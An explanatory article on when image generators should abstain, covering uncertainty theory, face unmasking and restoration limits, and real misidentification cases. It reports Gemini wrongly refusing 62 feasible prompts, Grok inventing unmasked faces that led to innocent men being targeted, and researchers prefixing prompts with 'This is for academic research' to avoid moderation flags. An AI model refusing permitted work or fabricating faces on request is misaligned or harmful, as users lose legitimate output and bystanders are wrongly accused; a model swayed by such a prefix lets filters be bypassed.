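# Abstention by image and video generators when the input does not settle the output

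## What it means for a request to leave the picture open

Image and video generators are machine-learning models that turn an input into a picture or a clip. The input may be a written description (a prompt) or a photograph with an instruction for changing it. Some inputs do not settle what the picture should show. A prompt can leave out a detail its author cares about, a photograph can hide what the user wants to see, and an instruction can ask for something that no picture could satisfy. Generators nearly always return a picture anyway. A generator abstains when it asks a question first or declines to generate, instead of guessing. Whether it should abstain depends on why the input falls short, which a viewer cannot tell from the finished picture.

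### How a generator arrives at a picture

A text-to-image model learns a probability distribution over pictures for any given prompt by training on a large collection of captioned images. Each run draws one sample from that distribution. Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation*, write the distribution as p(x | c), the probability of an image x given a condition c, which here is the text. Most of these models work by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using the prompt to guide each step. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so two runs of the prompt "a dog" may produce a beagle and then a poodle.

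Every possible result of this process is an image, so a plain text-to-image model has no output that means "no picture". If it returned a blank canvas, a user could not tell that from a fault. A product built on such a model can decline only if some other program checks the prompt or the result and sends back a message instead.

A unified multimodal model, which both reads and generates text and images, has more ways to respond. *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (2026) sorts existing ones into diffusion models adapted to also handle text, autoregressive models that produce words and fragments of images one after another in a single sequence, and hybrids of the two. These models matter for abstention because they can write before they draw. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (2026) describes models that reason by repeatedly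 writing a step, planning a drawing, making it, and commenting on the result in writing. When writing, such a model could also ask a question or explain that the request cannot work, and then stop.

In *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) represent a response as a pair (r, y), where r is text and y is either an image or the symbol ⊥, meaning that no image follows. However, the interfaces of some unified models always produce an image, even after the model has written that it declines.

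Whether a model abstains when it can depends largely on training. Reinforcement learning is a training method that scores each of the model's outputs with a number, called a reward, and shifts the model towards the kinds of output that scored higher.

### The set of acceptable pictures

A request can be treated as a list of yes-or-no tests that a picture has to pass. For an input image x and an instruction u, Shi and colleagues define the set of valid pictures as

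Y(x, u) = { y : C₁(x, u, y) = 1, …, Cₘ(x, u, y) = 1 }

where each C is one test, such as "the wall is now green" or "the rest of the photograph has not changed". A request is feasible if the set contains at least one picture and infeasible if it is empty. No model appears in the definition. A request that defeats every generator in existence is still feasible as long as some picture would pass the tests. Their benchmark, Draw-or-Decline, rests on this definition.

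It can be hard to tell whether any picture would satisfy a request. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, test generators on arrangements of coloured shapes, and any picture that meets all the constraints earns full credit. They point out that constraints can be compatible in pairs but impossible to meet together, as when A contains B, B contains C and C contains A. Models also report contradictions that don't exist. One prompt's constraints included nine red squares in one column and "not all in the same row". Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google model, replied that these two demands contradict each other, although nine squares stacked in a column occupy nine rows. Across two test sets the Gemini models returned no image 62 times, usually with a text calling the prompt contradictory or too complex and sometimes with no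 text. All 62 refusals were wrong, because each task had a reference picture that met all its constraints.

Deciding when a generator should abstain requires knowing more than which pictures fit the request. As far as the input shows, "a dog" and "my dog" fit the same pictures, but they differ in which of those pictures are suitable, meaning that the requester would accept them or, in a reconstruction, that they show what was really there. Comparing the pictures that fit with the pictures that are suitable separates five situations.

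| Situation | Example | Pictures that fit the input | Pictures that would do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "a dog" | any dog | any dog | nothing |
| One picture in mind | "my dog" | any dog | the user's dog | a fact the user has |
| Reconstruction | the face under a mask | any face that matches the visible part | the real face | a fact the photograph lacks |
| Infeasible request | dry the third pond in a photo of one pond | none | none | nothing that could help |
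| Unfamiliar concept | a little-known politician | portraits of that person | portraits of that person | knowledge in the model |

If a user who asks for "a dog" would accept any dog, the generator should draw one. But the user may have a particular dog in mind and not have thought to say so. Which of the top two rows the request belongs in therefore depends on what the user has in mind, and the prompt may not show it.

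A request for a picture of "my dog" gives the generator a hint, but no amount of training will teach it what that dog looks like. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) make this point about chatbots in *Position*. They argue that when a user provides too little information, more general knowledge cannot fill the gap, and that some of what is missing is private to the user. The user can quickly supply it by answering a question or sharing a photo.

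A request for the face under a mask is like a request for a picture of "my dog" in that one answer is right and the input does not contain it. But people usually ask for the face because they do not know it themselves, so asking them a question does not help. The visible eyes and forehead rule out many faces but leave many others possible. In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) call a generated face "at best a good guess" and suspect that the obstacle is the problem itself, not the power of the models.

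In an example from Shi and colleagues, the request is to dry out the third pond in a photograph that has only one. The task requires an edit to carry out the instruction and leave the rest of the photograph alone, so no picture can satisfy the request. Without the second requirement, the editor could paint in two more ponds and dry out the third. Asking the user a question can still be useful, but only because it may lead to a different request. The user may have miscounted and meant the one pond in the photograph.

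The politician's name settles whose face belongs in the picture, and photographs of that face exist, but the model never learned it. Who counts as little-known depends on the training data. Franchi and colleagues give the example of Kishida Fumio, a prime minister of Japan, whose face would be unknown to a model trained only on images from ImageNet, a standard research collection of labelled photographs. Like the guessed face under the mask, the resulting portrait shows a plausible person who is not the right one. But here, more training, an image search or a reference photo from the user would fix the problem.

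### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians have long sorted such cases by whether more information would remove the doubt. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of guessing whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be at fifty-fifty on both. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but they have nothing comparable to consult about the coin. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because it comes from the process itself, while uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from the guesser's ignorance. The difference may not matter to someone who must answer at once. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that it starts to matter when one can refuse the decision, delay it, or find out more, which are the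 options open to a generator that can abstain.

Franchi and colleagues apply the two terms to prompts. Their aleatoric example is the typo "fis", which could mean fish or fist. Even perfect knowledge of both would not determine which one the model should draw. Their epistemic example is the unknown prime minister.

Under this scheme, "a dog", "my dog" and the face under the mask all carry aleatoric uncertainty, because the input leaves several outcomes open. The little-known politician is a case of epistemic uncertainty. The third pond fits neither label well, since there is no right picture to be unsure about. A model can only be unsure whether a third pond exists, and counting the ponds settles that. So the two labels are not enough to determine when a generator should abstain. "A dog" and the masked face fall in the same class, but a generator that treated them alike would either ask users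 unnecessary questions about dogs or give investigators invented faces.

The labels are also less firm than the coin and the dictionary suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could call the toss better than chance, so the same uncertainty is aleatoric in one model of the situation and epistemic in another. The labels are even less stable in conversation. When the user has typed only "my dog", no amount of knowledge about dogs will help, which makes the uncertainty aleatoric. Once the model can ask, the uncertainty becomes reducible, which is supposed to be what defines epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that in a conversation the line between the two is blurry and ultimately subjective.

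Kirchhof and colleagues also show that specialists disagree in a much simpler case. Suppose a learner has ruled out all but two theories about a coin: that it always lands heads, or that it always lands tails. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if researchers measure it by how far the remaining theories disagree, but close to zero if they measure it by how many theories remain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) likewise finds that researchers use each term for several competing quantities. A common formula splits a prediction's total uncertainty into the average uncertainty within each candidate model, which it calls aleatoric, and the disagreement between the candidates, which it calls epistemic. In tests that Kirchhof and colleagues report, estimates of the two parts rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice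 they measured much the same thing.

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" remain usable if we fix the input first. For a given prompt or photograph, uncertainty is aleatoric if it would remain even for a perfectly informed model, and epistemic otherwise. Whether someone could add to the input is a separate question, and often the more useful one for abstention.

### Abstention and safety refusal

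A system may also return no picture because its rules forbid the content. This is a safety refusal, and it doesn't depend on whether the input settles the picture, since a request for a forbidden image can be very detailed. Systems can also refuse by mistake, and *OVERT* (2025) is a benchmark of harmless prompts that text-to-image models are liable to reject because they resemble forbidden ones.

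Counting missing images does not distinguish safety refusals from abstentions. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four generators 1,831 short scene descriptions that leave out an attribute such as a person's race or religion, for example "a person sprinting on a track field". Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, which Google also calls Nano Banana 2, returned no image for 21.2% of the requests. These were probably safety refusals, even though every prompt left something open. Most of the missing images were for prompts about race, religion and profession, and when Li and colleagues gave the same model 720 difficult prompts about coloured shapes, it failed to return an image only three times. A filter for sensitive subjects would produce that contrast, but caution about unspecified details would not obviously do so.

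Testing for abstention therefore requires checking both that no image was produced and why. Shi and colleagues formally count a response to an infeasible request as abstention only if the text states that the request cannot be met and no image follows. Returning the original photograph unchanged does not count.

### If every prompt is underdetermined

An underdetermined request is one that several materially different pictures fit equally well, with nothing in the input to choose between them. It seems natural to tell a generator to abstain whenever it meets one. The objection is that this rule would shut the generator down:

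1. Any prompt of reasonable length leaves out a great deal of visual detail.
2. A picture has to settle most of that detail one way or another.
3. So for any prompt there are many different pictures that fit it equally well, and every prompt is underdetermined.
4. The rule is to abstain whenever the request is underdetermined.
5. So the generator never draws anything.

*Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) provides evidence for the opening premise, though it does not draw the conclusion. A prompt rarely mentions where the light comes from or what the carpet looks like. "A monkey cutting a cake" implies an unnamed knife, or something like one. "A man counting money in a car" leaves open the currency and the side the steering wheel is on. Prompts can also omit the angle of view, the distance, the lens, and whether the result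 should look like a photograph. Some prompts are also ambiguous. In "the man picked up the bat", the bat may be an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

Longer prompts do not help, because a prompt that fixed every detail might have to grow to the scale of the pixels. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, recall the Jorge Luis Borges story in which mapmakers pursue accuracy until their map is as large as the empire, and useless. A picture can also be vague in places, and Hutchinson and colleagues suggest blurred backgrounds, stick figures, or people seen from behind. That works for a face or a carpet, but not for the word "bat", since there is no good way to blur the difference between a flying mammal and a piece of wood.

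The third step fails because it moves from "different" to "materially different" without an argument. Two pictures of a dog that differ in lighting are different, but hardly anyone who asked for a dog would care. As Pranav M R and colleagues say, a useful prompt states what is essential and leaves the rest implicit. Their example is a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more than the food.

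They calculate the value of a question as the expected score of the best picture the assistant can make after hearing the answer, minus the expected score of the best picture it can make now. Suppose the table might be oak, pine, walnut or glass, all equally likely to the assistant. The furniture seller would score the picture 10 with the right table and 2 with a wrong one. Drawing at once scores (10 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 4 on average, and asking first scores 10, so the question is worth 6, minus a penalty for the interruption. A teacher who needs a breakfast scene for a vocabulary sheet would score it 10 with any table, so the same question is worth nothing, even though the prompt and the number of pictures that fit it are the same.

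Responding well to an open request includes making good choices about the details it leaves out. *Draw and Tell* (2026) judges generators on short open prompts partly by whether they make "sensible and rich choices" about these details. For the single word "water", a close-up of a splashing droplet scored 8 out of 10, while a plain rippled surface, correct but generic, scored 6. A generator that responded by asking "what sort of water?" would do worse by this standard, and most people who type one word would probably agree. The standard makes sense only where any fitting picture will do, so it would be a bad way to judge a reconstructed face.

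The masked face also shows that the value of asking a question cannot be the whole test. The user doesn't know what is under the mask, so asking has no value, as with the teacher's table, but that doesn't mean the generator should go ahead and draw. The assistant that Pranav M R and colleagues describe always finishes with a description to draw from, so their formula compares asking with drawing and leaves out returning nothing. If returning no picture is an option with a value of zero, it can be better than guessing the face, because a wrong face that someone acts on has negative value. The right response depends on whether the open detail matters to the user or to the truth of the picture. If it matters to the user, a question may settle it. If it matters to the truth and nobody present knows the answer, the choice is between declining and marking the guess as a guess.

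This answers the objection, but it introduces a difficulty. The number of pictures that fit can in principle be determined from the request, whereas whether a detail matters depends on what the picture is for, which prompts seldom mention. The same masked photograph may come from a novelist who wants a face for a character and would accept any that fits, or from someone trying to identify a suspect. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that the loss from a missing detail is rarely known in advance and that the assistant has to predict it.

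Some open details also matter to people other than the user. All four generators that Dai and colleagues tested drew a white couple for a prompt about a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom. Qwen-Image, an openly available generator, drew the stereotype in 52% of its images for their neutral prompts and the opposite in 5%. The researchers had picked those prompts because Qwen-Image tended to draw the stereotype for them, so the figures do not describe prompts in general. A user who would accept any wedding couple loses nothing from such a picture, and there is no fact for it to get wrong, but the people whom the generator keeps leaving out may well mind. Asking every user about the couple's race would be an odd way to address this. Hutchinson and colleagues instead propose that the generator return a varied set of pictures, which does not require it to abstain.

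## When the true answer is missing from the input: masked faces and blurred photographs

A reconstruction starts from a damaged record of something real, such as a blurred photograph or a face behind a mask. Researchers call recovering the original an inverse problem. Blurring a sharp picture is easy, and the same blur always gives the same result. The inverse problem is to find the sharp picture that produced the blurred one. Usually many pictures fit, because blurring and masking destroy information.

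### One blurred pixel

Suppose a camera averages each square block of four pixels into one. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and one merged pixel has the value 100. The four original values must then add up to 400. They could have been 100, 100, 100 and 100, or 40, 80, 120 and 160, or 0, 200, 0 and 200. If all values are whole numbers, there are 8,752,741 possible arrangements.

Some of the sharp pictures that could have produced a damaged input are much likelier than others. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and where they differ there is often a clean edge. A model trained on many photographs can use these patterns, and the rest of the picture, to estimate the posterior distribution p(x | y), which is the probability of each sharp picture x given the damaged input y. Even a perfect model would still have aleatoric uncertainty about which scene was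 in front of the camera.

A mask removes more information than a blur because it deletes pixels instead of averaging them, which leaves no average that the missing values have to match.

### Why a sharp guess is further from the truth

Suppose, for simplicity, that the surroundings leave only two equally likely possibilities for the block of four. The block lies on a vertical edge that is either dark on the left and bright on the right (0, 200, 0, 200, reading row by row) or the reverse (200, 0, 200, 0).

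A restoration program could return the average of the two possible edges, a flat grey patch of 100s. Every pixel is then wrong by 100 whichever edge was real, and the squared error is 4 × 100² = 40,000. The program could instead pick one of the two edges at random. It would be exactly right half the time, but otherwise every pixel would be wrong by 200, for a squared error of 4 × 200² = 160,000. The expected squared error is therefore 80,000, twice that of the grey patch.

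The factor of two is general. Let m be the average of all the sharp pictures that fit, weighted by their probabilities, and let V be the mean squared distance between the true picture x and m. Now draw a guess x̂ at random from the posterior distribution. The error of the guess is

x̂ − x = (x̂ − m) − (x − m)

and its mean square is

E‖x̂ − x‖² = E‖x̂ − m‖² + E‖x − m‖² − 2E⟨x̂ − m, x − m⟩ = V + V − 0 = 2V

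The first two terms both equal V because the guess and the truth follow the same distribution. The third is zero because the program draws its guess without access to the truth, so the two deviations are unrelated. Returning m gives an expected squared error of V, and returning any other fixed answer g adds the squared distance from g to m. So the blurry average has the lowest possible expected squared error, and a sharp sample from exactly the right distribution has twice that.

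Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved this as part of a wider result. They separate two things that people run together when they call a restoration good. Distortion is how far the restored picture is from the true one. Perceptual quality is how hard it is to tell restored pictures from real photographs, whether or not they resemble the right original. For each permitted level of distortion D, they ask how close any method could bring its outputs to the distribution of real photographs:

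P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Here Δ measures the difference between a restored picture and its original, and d measures the distance between the two distributions. Blau and Michaeli prove that P(D) never rises as D grows and that, for most common choices of d, it is convex. Past a certain point, a method can gain realism only by losing accuracy. A method that is already very accurate must give up a lot of realism to become slightly more accurate, and the reverse holds for a method that is already very realistic. This conflict exists for every measure of distortion, although it tends to be milder for measures that capture the content of a picture.

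They also looked for the pattern in 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold. Under each of the six distortion measures they tried, no program was both highly accurate and highly realistic. The most realistic programs had nearly √2 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones. Their squared error was therefore nearly double, close to what the theorem gives for random draws.

Returning the single most probable picture does not solve the problem. Blau and Michaeli added noise to a set of images in which about one in eleven was blank and the rest showed handwritten digits. As the noise grew, choosing the most probable image returned more and more blanks. All the blanks are identical while every handwritten digit is slightly different, so a blank is the most likely single picture even though most of the images contain a digit.

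Doubling is also not the lowest possible price for realism. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) shows that perfectly realistic methods with less error than a random draw often exist. It derives an exact formula for squared error, which *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) states as

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

D* is the error of the blurry average, P* is the distance between the distribution of blurry averages and that of real pictures, and P is the distance one is willing to accept. With perfect realism (P = 0), the lowest possible error is therefore D* + P*². Suppose a single brightness value follows a bell curve with variance 1, and noise of the same variance is added. The averaged estimate has an error of 0.5 and a random draw has 1.0, but the best realistic method gets down to about 0.59 by stretching the averaged estimates until they are as spread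 out as real values. For images, *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024) describes an equivalent method that first predicts the average, then turns it into a realistic picture with the least overall change.

These reductions in error come from the easier parts of a picture, where the average is already close to the truth. If every input were as ambiguous as the edge, P*² would equal V and the error would again be double. No method of this kind can determine which side of the edge was dark.

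Near the limit, a user who compares two restorations by eye and picks the sharper one gets the version that is, on average, further from the original. That may be a sensible choice for a holiday snapshot, but Blau and Michaeli mention medical imaging as a field where accuracy should come first. When the truth matters, the blurry version also has the advantage that its errors are visible, so hardly anyone would mistake a blurred chin for a record of the real one.

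### How close unmasked faces come

Cooper and Farid measured the errors on faces whose true appearance they knew. They used ArcFace, a face-recognition system that turns each face into a list of 512 numbers. The similarity of two faces is the cosine of the angle between their lists, from −1 for a mismatch to 1 for a perfect match.

To find out what scores ordinary photographs get, they compared two photographs of each of 100 people, taken in different places, lighting and poses. They also compared 9,800 pairs of different people of the same gender and race, and 63 pairs of celebrity lookalikes from a *People* magazine article.

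The main test used portraits of 400 people, half of them women, split equally among Black, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian people. The researchers covered everything below roughly the bridge of the nose and asked OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to return the full face. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had no programming interface for editing images, so they ran 80 of the faces through its website. A second test paired press photographs of 91 US senators in Covid masks with their official portraits. For this test, the researchers asked ChatGPT and Gemini for a realistic reconstruction of the features under the mask.

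| Faces compared | Mean similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two photographs of the same person | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Original and Gemini's version, lower half covered | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Original and Grok's version, lower half covered | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Senator's portrait and ChatGPT's unmasking | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Senator's portrait and Gemini's unmasking | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Original and ChatGPT's version, lower half covered | 0.34 | 0.10 |
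| Celebrity lookalikes | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Different people of the same gender and race | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The generated faces resemble the right person more than a lookalike would, but much less than a second photograph would. The half-face test probably overstates the models' ability, because they had the real eyes and forehead to work from and the comparison photograph had the same pose and lighting as the input. The senators' portraits often differed from the masked photographs in pose, lighting and even facial hair, as they would in a real investigation. Cooper and Farid write that both models did worse on the senators than on the half faces, but their averages show this only for Gemini. ChatGPT's average was higher on the senators (0.41) than on the half faces (0.34). In the half-face test, both models scored lower for women than for men. Scores also differed by race, with Gemini doing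 worst on East Asian faces and ChatGPT doing best on South Asian faces.

A score of 0.41 is far above the strangers' mean of 0.04, but whether it is enough to find someone depends on how many faces one searches. Cooper and Farid did not run a search, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If strangers' scores follow a bell curve with that mean and a standard deviation of 0.08, about two strangers in a million would reach 0.41 by chance. The right person would probably come first in a line-up of ten, but among a hundred million faces on the internet, nearly two hundred strangers would match the generated face at least that well. Almost no strangers would reach 0.71, the score for a genuine second photograph of the person.

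Cooper and Farid also had each model unmask one senator 100 times. ChatGPT's faces scored between 0.29 and 0.54 against the portrait, with a mean of 0.42. Gemini's scored between 0.21 and 0.36, with a mean of 0.28. Gemini's scores varied less, but its best was lower than ChatGPT's average. Similarly, in the edge example, a program that always put the dark side on the left would be perfectly consistent but wrong half the time. Consistency is therefore not evidence of accuracy, which matters for any system that would decide whether to abstain by generating the face several times and checking whether the results agree. The test covers only one senator, and its scores measure each face's similarity to the portrait, not to the other 99 faces, so two faces with the same score could still look different.

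Better models could recover faces more faithfully, up to a point. On the same 400 half-covered faces Gemini scored 0.52 and ChatGPT only 0.34, so ChatGPT must have left some of the available information unused. But theory supports the suspicion of Cooper and Farid that the problem itself sets a limit. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) restates a standard result of estimation theory, which for a single unknown value X and any estimate X̂ made from an input Y says

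E[(X̂ − X)²] ≥ e^(2h(X|Y)) / 2πe

The conditional entropy h(X|Y) measures how spread out the possible true answers are once the input is known. The right-hand side does not depend on the model, so more training can bring the error down towards this lower bound, but only a different input, such as another photograph of the same person, can reduce the bound. According to the same work, uncertainty grows as restored pictures become more realistic, and the trade-off between realism and accuracy follows from this.

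### Invented faces in two shootings

On 7 January 2026 a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users on X uploaded images of the agent and asked Grok to take off his mask, and Grok did. In a PolitiFact fact-check, *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, Tuquero (2026) found several versions in circulation, including one in which the man was smiling.

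The pictures spread with a name, Steve Grove. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reported that the origin of the name was not immediately clear. Cooper and Farid, whose study responds to the incident, say that the name came from a reverse image search on the unmasked face. At least two men with that name, neither linked to the shooting, became targets. One was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. The other owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and had never been to Minnesota, but resembled the generated face. According to Tuquero, Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. News organisations later identified the agent as someone else.

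The killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in Utah on 10 September 2025 led to the opposite mistake. The FBI published grainy pictures of a person of interest, and users asked Grok to enhance them. A Utah sheriff's office reposted one result as a "much clearer image of the suspect", and later added that it appeared to be AI-enhanced. CBS News found an enhanced version in which the man looked much older than the 22-year-old suspect. PolitiFact reported that Grok had replaced the flag design on the man's shirt with random shapes, and that a request for better quality produced a lookalike of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president.

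After the arrest, people compared the mugshot with an AI-generated picture. DW's *Fact check* (2025) describes how they noticed that the ears, mouth and face shape did not match, and concluded that the FBI had the wrong man. An invented face led people to accuse strangers in Minneapolis and to doubt a correct identification in Utah. The Utah input showed the lower face poorly rather than hiding all of it.

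The problem extends to objects. After another fatal shooting in Minneapolis, of Alex Pretti in January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security released a photograph of a confiscated weapon, and people used AI tools to sharpen blurry video for comparison. CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* quotes Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat, who said the tools produced crisp images of a weapon that did not match the original.

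The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosts guidance for people who run and review face searches, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing*. It warns that a generated image may look better but be worth less as evidence. In one example, a search with the original security-camera image returned the right person's mugshot, though with a low score. After a generative tool enlarged and sharpened the image, the mugshot no longer appeared among the candidates. The tool had changed the shape of the mouth and added detail and colour around the eyes. The guidance also warns of false matches with high scores, and of results that may misrepresent the subject's age or racial features because of the tool's training data.

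It does not forbid such tools, but it calls for "extreme caution" and sets one firm rule, that whoever decides whether a candidate is a possible match must compare that candidate with the original image, never with the generated one. The rule would have helped in both shootings. In Minneapolis the original showed a masked man, and comparing candidates with it could not have singled out a shop owner in Missouri. But the rule covers only the final decision. If the search ran on an invented face, it returned people who resemble that face, and the right person may not be among them.

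### Error ranges for restored images

A restoration program could also report how wrong it might be. Conformal prediction can attach error ranges with a guarantee to a picture made by any model. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, needs a set of examples with known answers that the model has not trained on.

A restoration program can be calibrated on 99 blurred photographs whose sharp originals are available. The program restores each one, and we record how far the restored brightness at a chosen pixel is from the true brightness. If the 90th smallest of the 99 errors is 30, the program reports its restored value plus or minus 30 for a new blurred photograph. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls among the lowest 90 is 90%. This holds whatever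 the quality of the model, though a poor model gets wide ranges.

For the block on the edge, the grey estimate of 100 is always wrong by 100, so each pixel gets a range from 0 to 200. These ranges are correct but not very informative. They also leave out information the program has, that the two sides differ and only their order is in doubt. Taken separately, the four ranges would allow a plain grey patch, which cannot occur. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) lists several attempts to do better. One puts ranges on the main directions in which the whole picture could vary, which for this block means a single range for "left minus right". Another puts them on meaningful attributes of the image, and others put them on a single number used in a later task.

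Current work tries to make the ranges narrower or easier to use. *QUTCC* (2025) reports narrower ranges than earlier methods of its kind and needs no task-specific labels. A doctor looking through an endoscope wants a picture and has little use for a lower and an upper limit at every pixel. *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution* (2026) therefore proposes Conformal Failure Masks, which flag the areas of an enlarged endoscopy image where the added detail may be wrong. The doctor still gets a single picture, and flagging its doubtful areas is a form of partial abstention.

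The guarantee holds only on average over many photographs, so a method with 90% coverage overall could do much worse on one kind of face if it did better on others. It also fails if the new picture comes from a different source than the calibration examples, and a frame from a bystander's phone is unlikely to resemble whatever set a company calibrated on. When the input contains almost no information about the missing part, the range has to be wide. A properly calibrated range for the chin of the agent in Minneapolis would have included most men's chins. That would not have satisfied the people who asked, but it would have shown them that the photograph could not identify him.

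### A phone camera that leaves people alone

At least one mass-market product limits reconstruction in part of the image. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, released in August 2025, has a feature called Pro Res Zoom that magnifies up to 100 times. At that magnification the sensor records very little, and a diffusion model fills in the detail. PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 10 Series Hands-On* (2025) reports that, according to Google's representatives, a "different enhancement algorithm" handles people in the frame to prevent inaccurate representations. Android Authority also reports that Google said the diffusion model does not apply to people.

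Google's descriptions are less explicit. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* calls the zoom "best used for wildlife, landscapes and landmarks". Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away* covers the newer Pixel 11 Pro, which zooms up to 120 times. It explains that beyond 30 times, generative AI rebuilds the image "with new, detail-rich pixels", but it does not mention people. PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) found that the feature worked on animals and objects but still would not modify people.

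Caution makes sense because diffusion upscaling can change what a person looks like. Android Authority ran a picture of one person through a diffusion upscaler and got eight slightly different people, with changes to the eyes, eyebrows, hairline and facial structure. But leaving people out of the upscaling can make them look out of place. In one sample photograph that Android Authority published, four pedestrians on a promenade looked like stickers because everything around them was sharper.

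The camera applies the rule when it recognises a person, regardless of how much the input leaves open. A ship's name or a line of distant text also has one right answer, but the camera guesses at it anyway. On the Pixel 10 Pro, the name *Spirit of Baltimore* came out looking more like Cyrillic. PetaPixel saw nonsense shapes on the Pixel 11 Pro where the source text was too small to read. Garbled letters are easier to notice than an invented face, which usually does not look wrong.

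For everything else, the Pixel 10 Pro has a safeguard. According to Google's *Take high-quality photos on your Pixel phone or tablet*, each press of the shutter button above 30 times zoom produces two images, one enhanced with generative AI and one enhanced without it.

Among the general-purpose chatbots, Grok removed the agent's mask on request. ChatGPT and Gemini did the same for Cooper and Farid, but automatic moderation occasionally flagged the requests, so the two researchers started every prompt with "This is for academic research".

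## What a generator can do other than guess

A written description of a man can leave out his hair colour, but a photorealistic picture of him has to show hair of some colour, a bald head or a hat. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether every picture has to be this specific. If every picture did, a generator could avoid guessing only by not drawing.

### Pictures that leave details open

Someone who imagines a tiger usually cannot tell how many stripes it has. In 1969 Daniel Dennett used this to argue that mental images are not pictures, since a picture of a tiger always has a definite number of stripes. David Armstrong had given a similar example, a speckled hen, the year before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* covers the argument and replies to it. Dennett also noted that one can imagine a tall woman in a hat without settling whether she is wearing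 a watch. A picture of her, he argued, must show her with or without one unless her wrists are hidden.

Ned Block, Jerry Fodor and Michael Tye replied that this holds for photographs but not for pictures in general. Someone who draws a woman as a stick figure may not address whether she is wearing a watch. Block calls a picture that hides her wrists "explicitly noncommittal" about the watch, and the stick figure "inexplicitly noncommittal".

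Other techniques leave less open than a stick figure does. Cropping and overlap leave details open by hiding them. *How many stripes are on the tiger in my dreams?* (Fink, 2019) gives the example of a picture of the cartoon character Tony the Tiger with 13 visible stripes. The picture leaves his total number of stripes open because his lower body and the back of his head are out of view, and two of the visible stripes may be parts of the same one. A silhouette leaves the face open but fixes the outline, including much of the haircut. Fodor suggested that an out-of-focus picture may have no definite number of stripes at all. But blurring keeps the average colour of each patch, so it can hide where a man parts his hair without hiding whether he is blond.

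Viewers also do not take in everything that a picture settles. Munton argues in *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen* that vision routinely picks up general properties without the more specific ones. A generated picture of a kitchen shows a definite number of wall tiles, but hardly any viewers will form a belief about how many there are, though they may well remember a stove beside the window.

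So pictures can leave details open, but mostly by giving up the photographic detail that people often want from them.

### The retreat to a vaguer statement

It is easier to be vague in words than in images. Suppose a language model has to complete "Allan Peiper was born in" but does not know that Peiper, an Australian cyclist, was born in the state of Victoria. It could still truthfully write "Australia". In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) name this strategy after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs but assert only what they know.

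They tested whether language models make the move, using facts about people, companies and products. To simulate unfamiliar subjects, they replaced the real names with invented ones. They used Pythia models, whose training text is public, so they could check how often a name occurred in it. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. In models with more than two billion parameters, the classifiers separated real names from invented ones with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other classifiers could predict, just before the answer, whether it would be specific or vague.

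The models' answers did not reflect this information and were overwhelmingly specific for both real and invented names. When the researchers compared set answers, the larger models rated a wrong specific answer as more likely than a correct vague one such as "his hometown", while the smallest models rated the correct vague answer as more likely.

The Pythia models date from 2023 and were trained only to continue text. People who write "was born in" nearly always name a place next, so the test partly measures how people write. An assistant with further training might behave differently. Still, the study shows that a model can contain a usable signal that it lacks the answer without using it to decide what to output. An image generator with such a signal would also need a vaguer picture to fall back on, or a way to add words.

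### Six responses to one request

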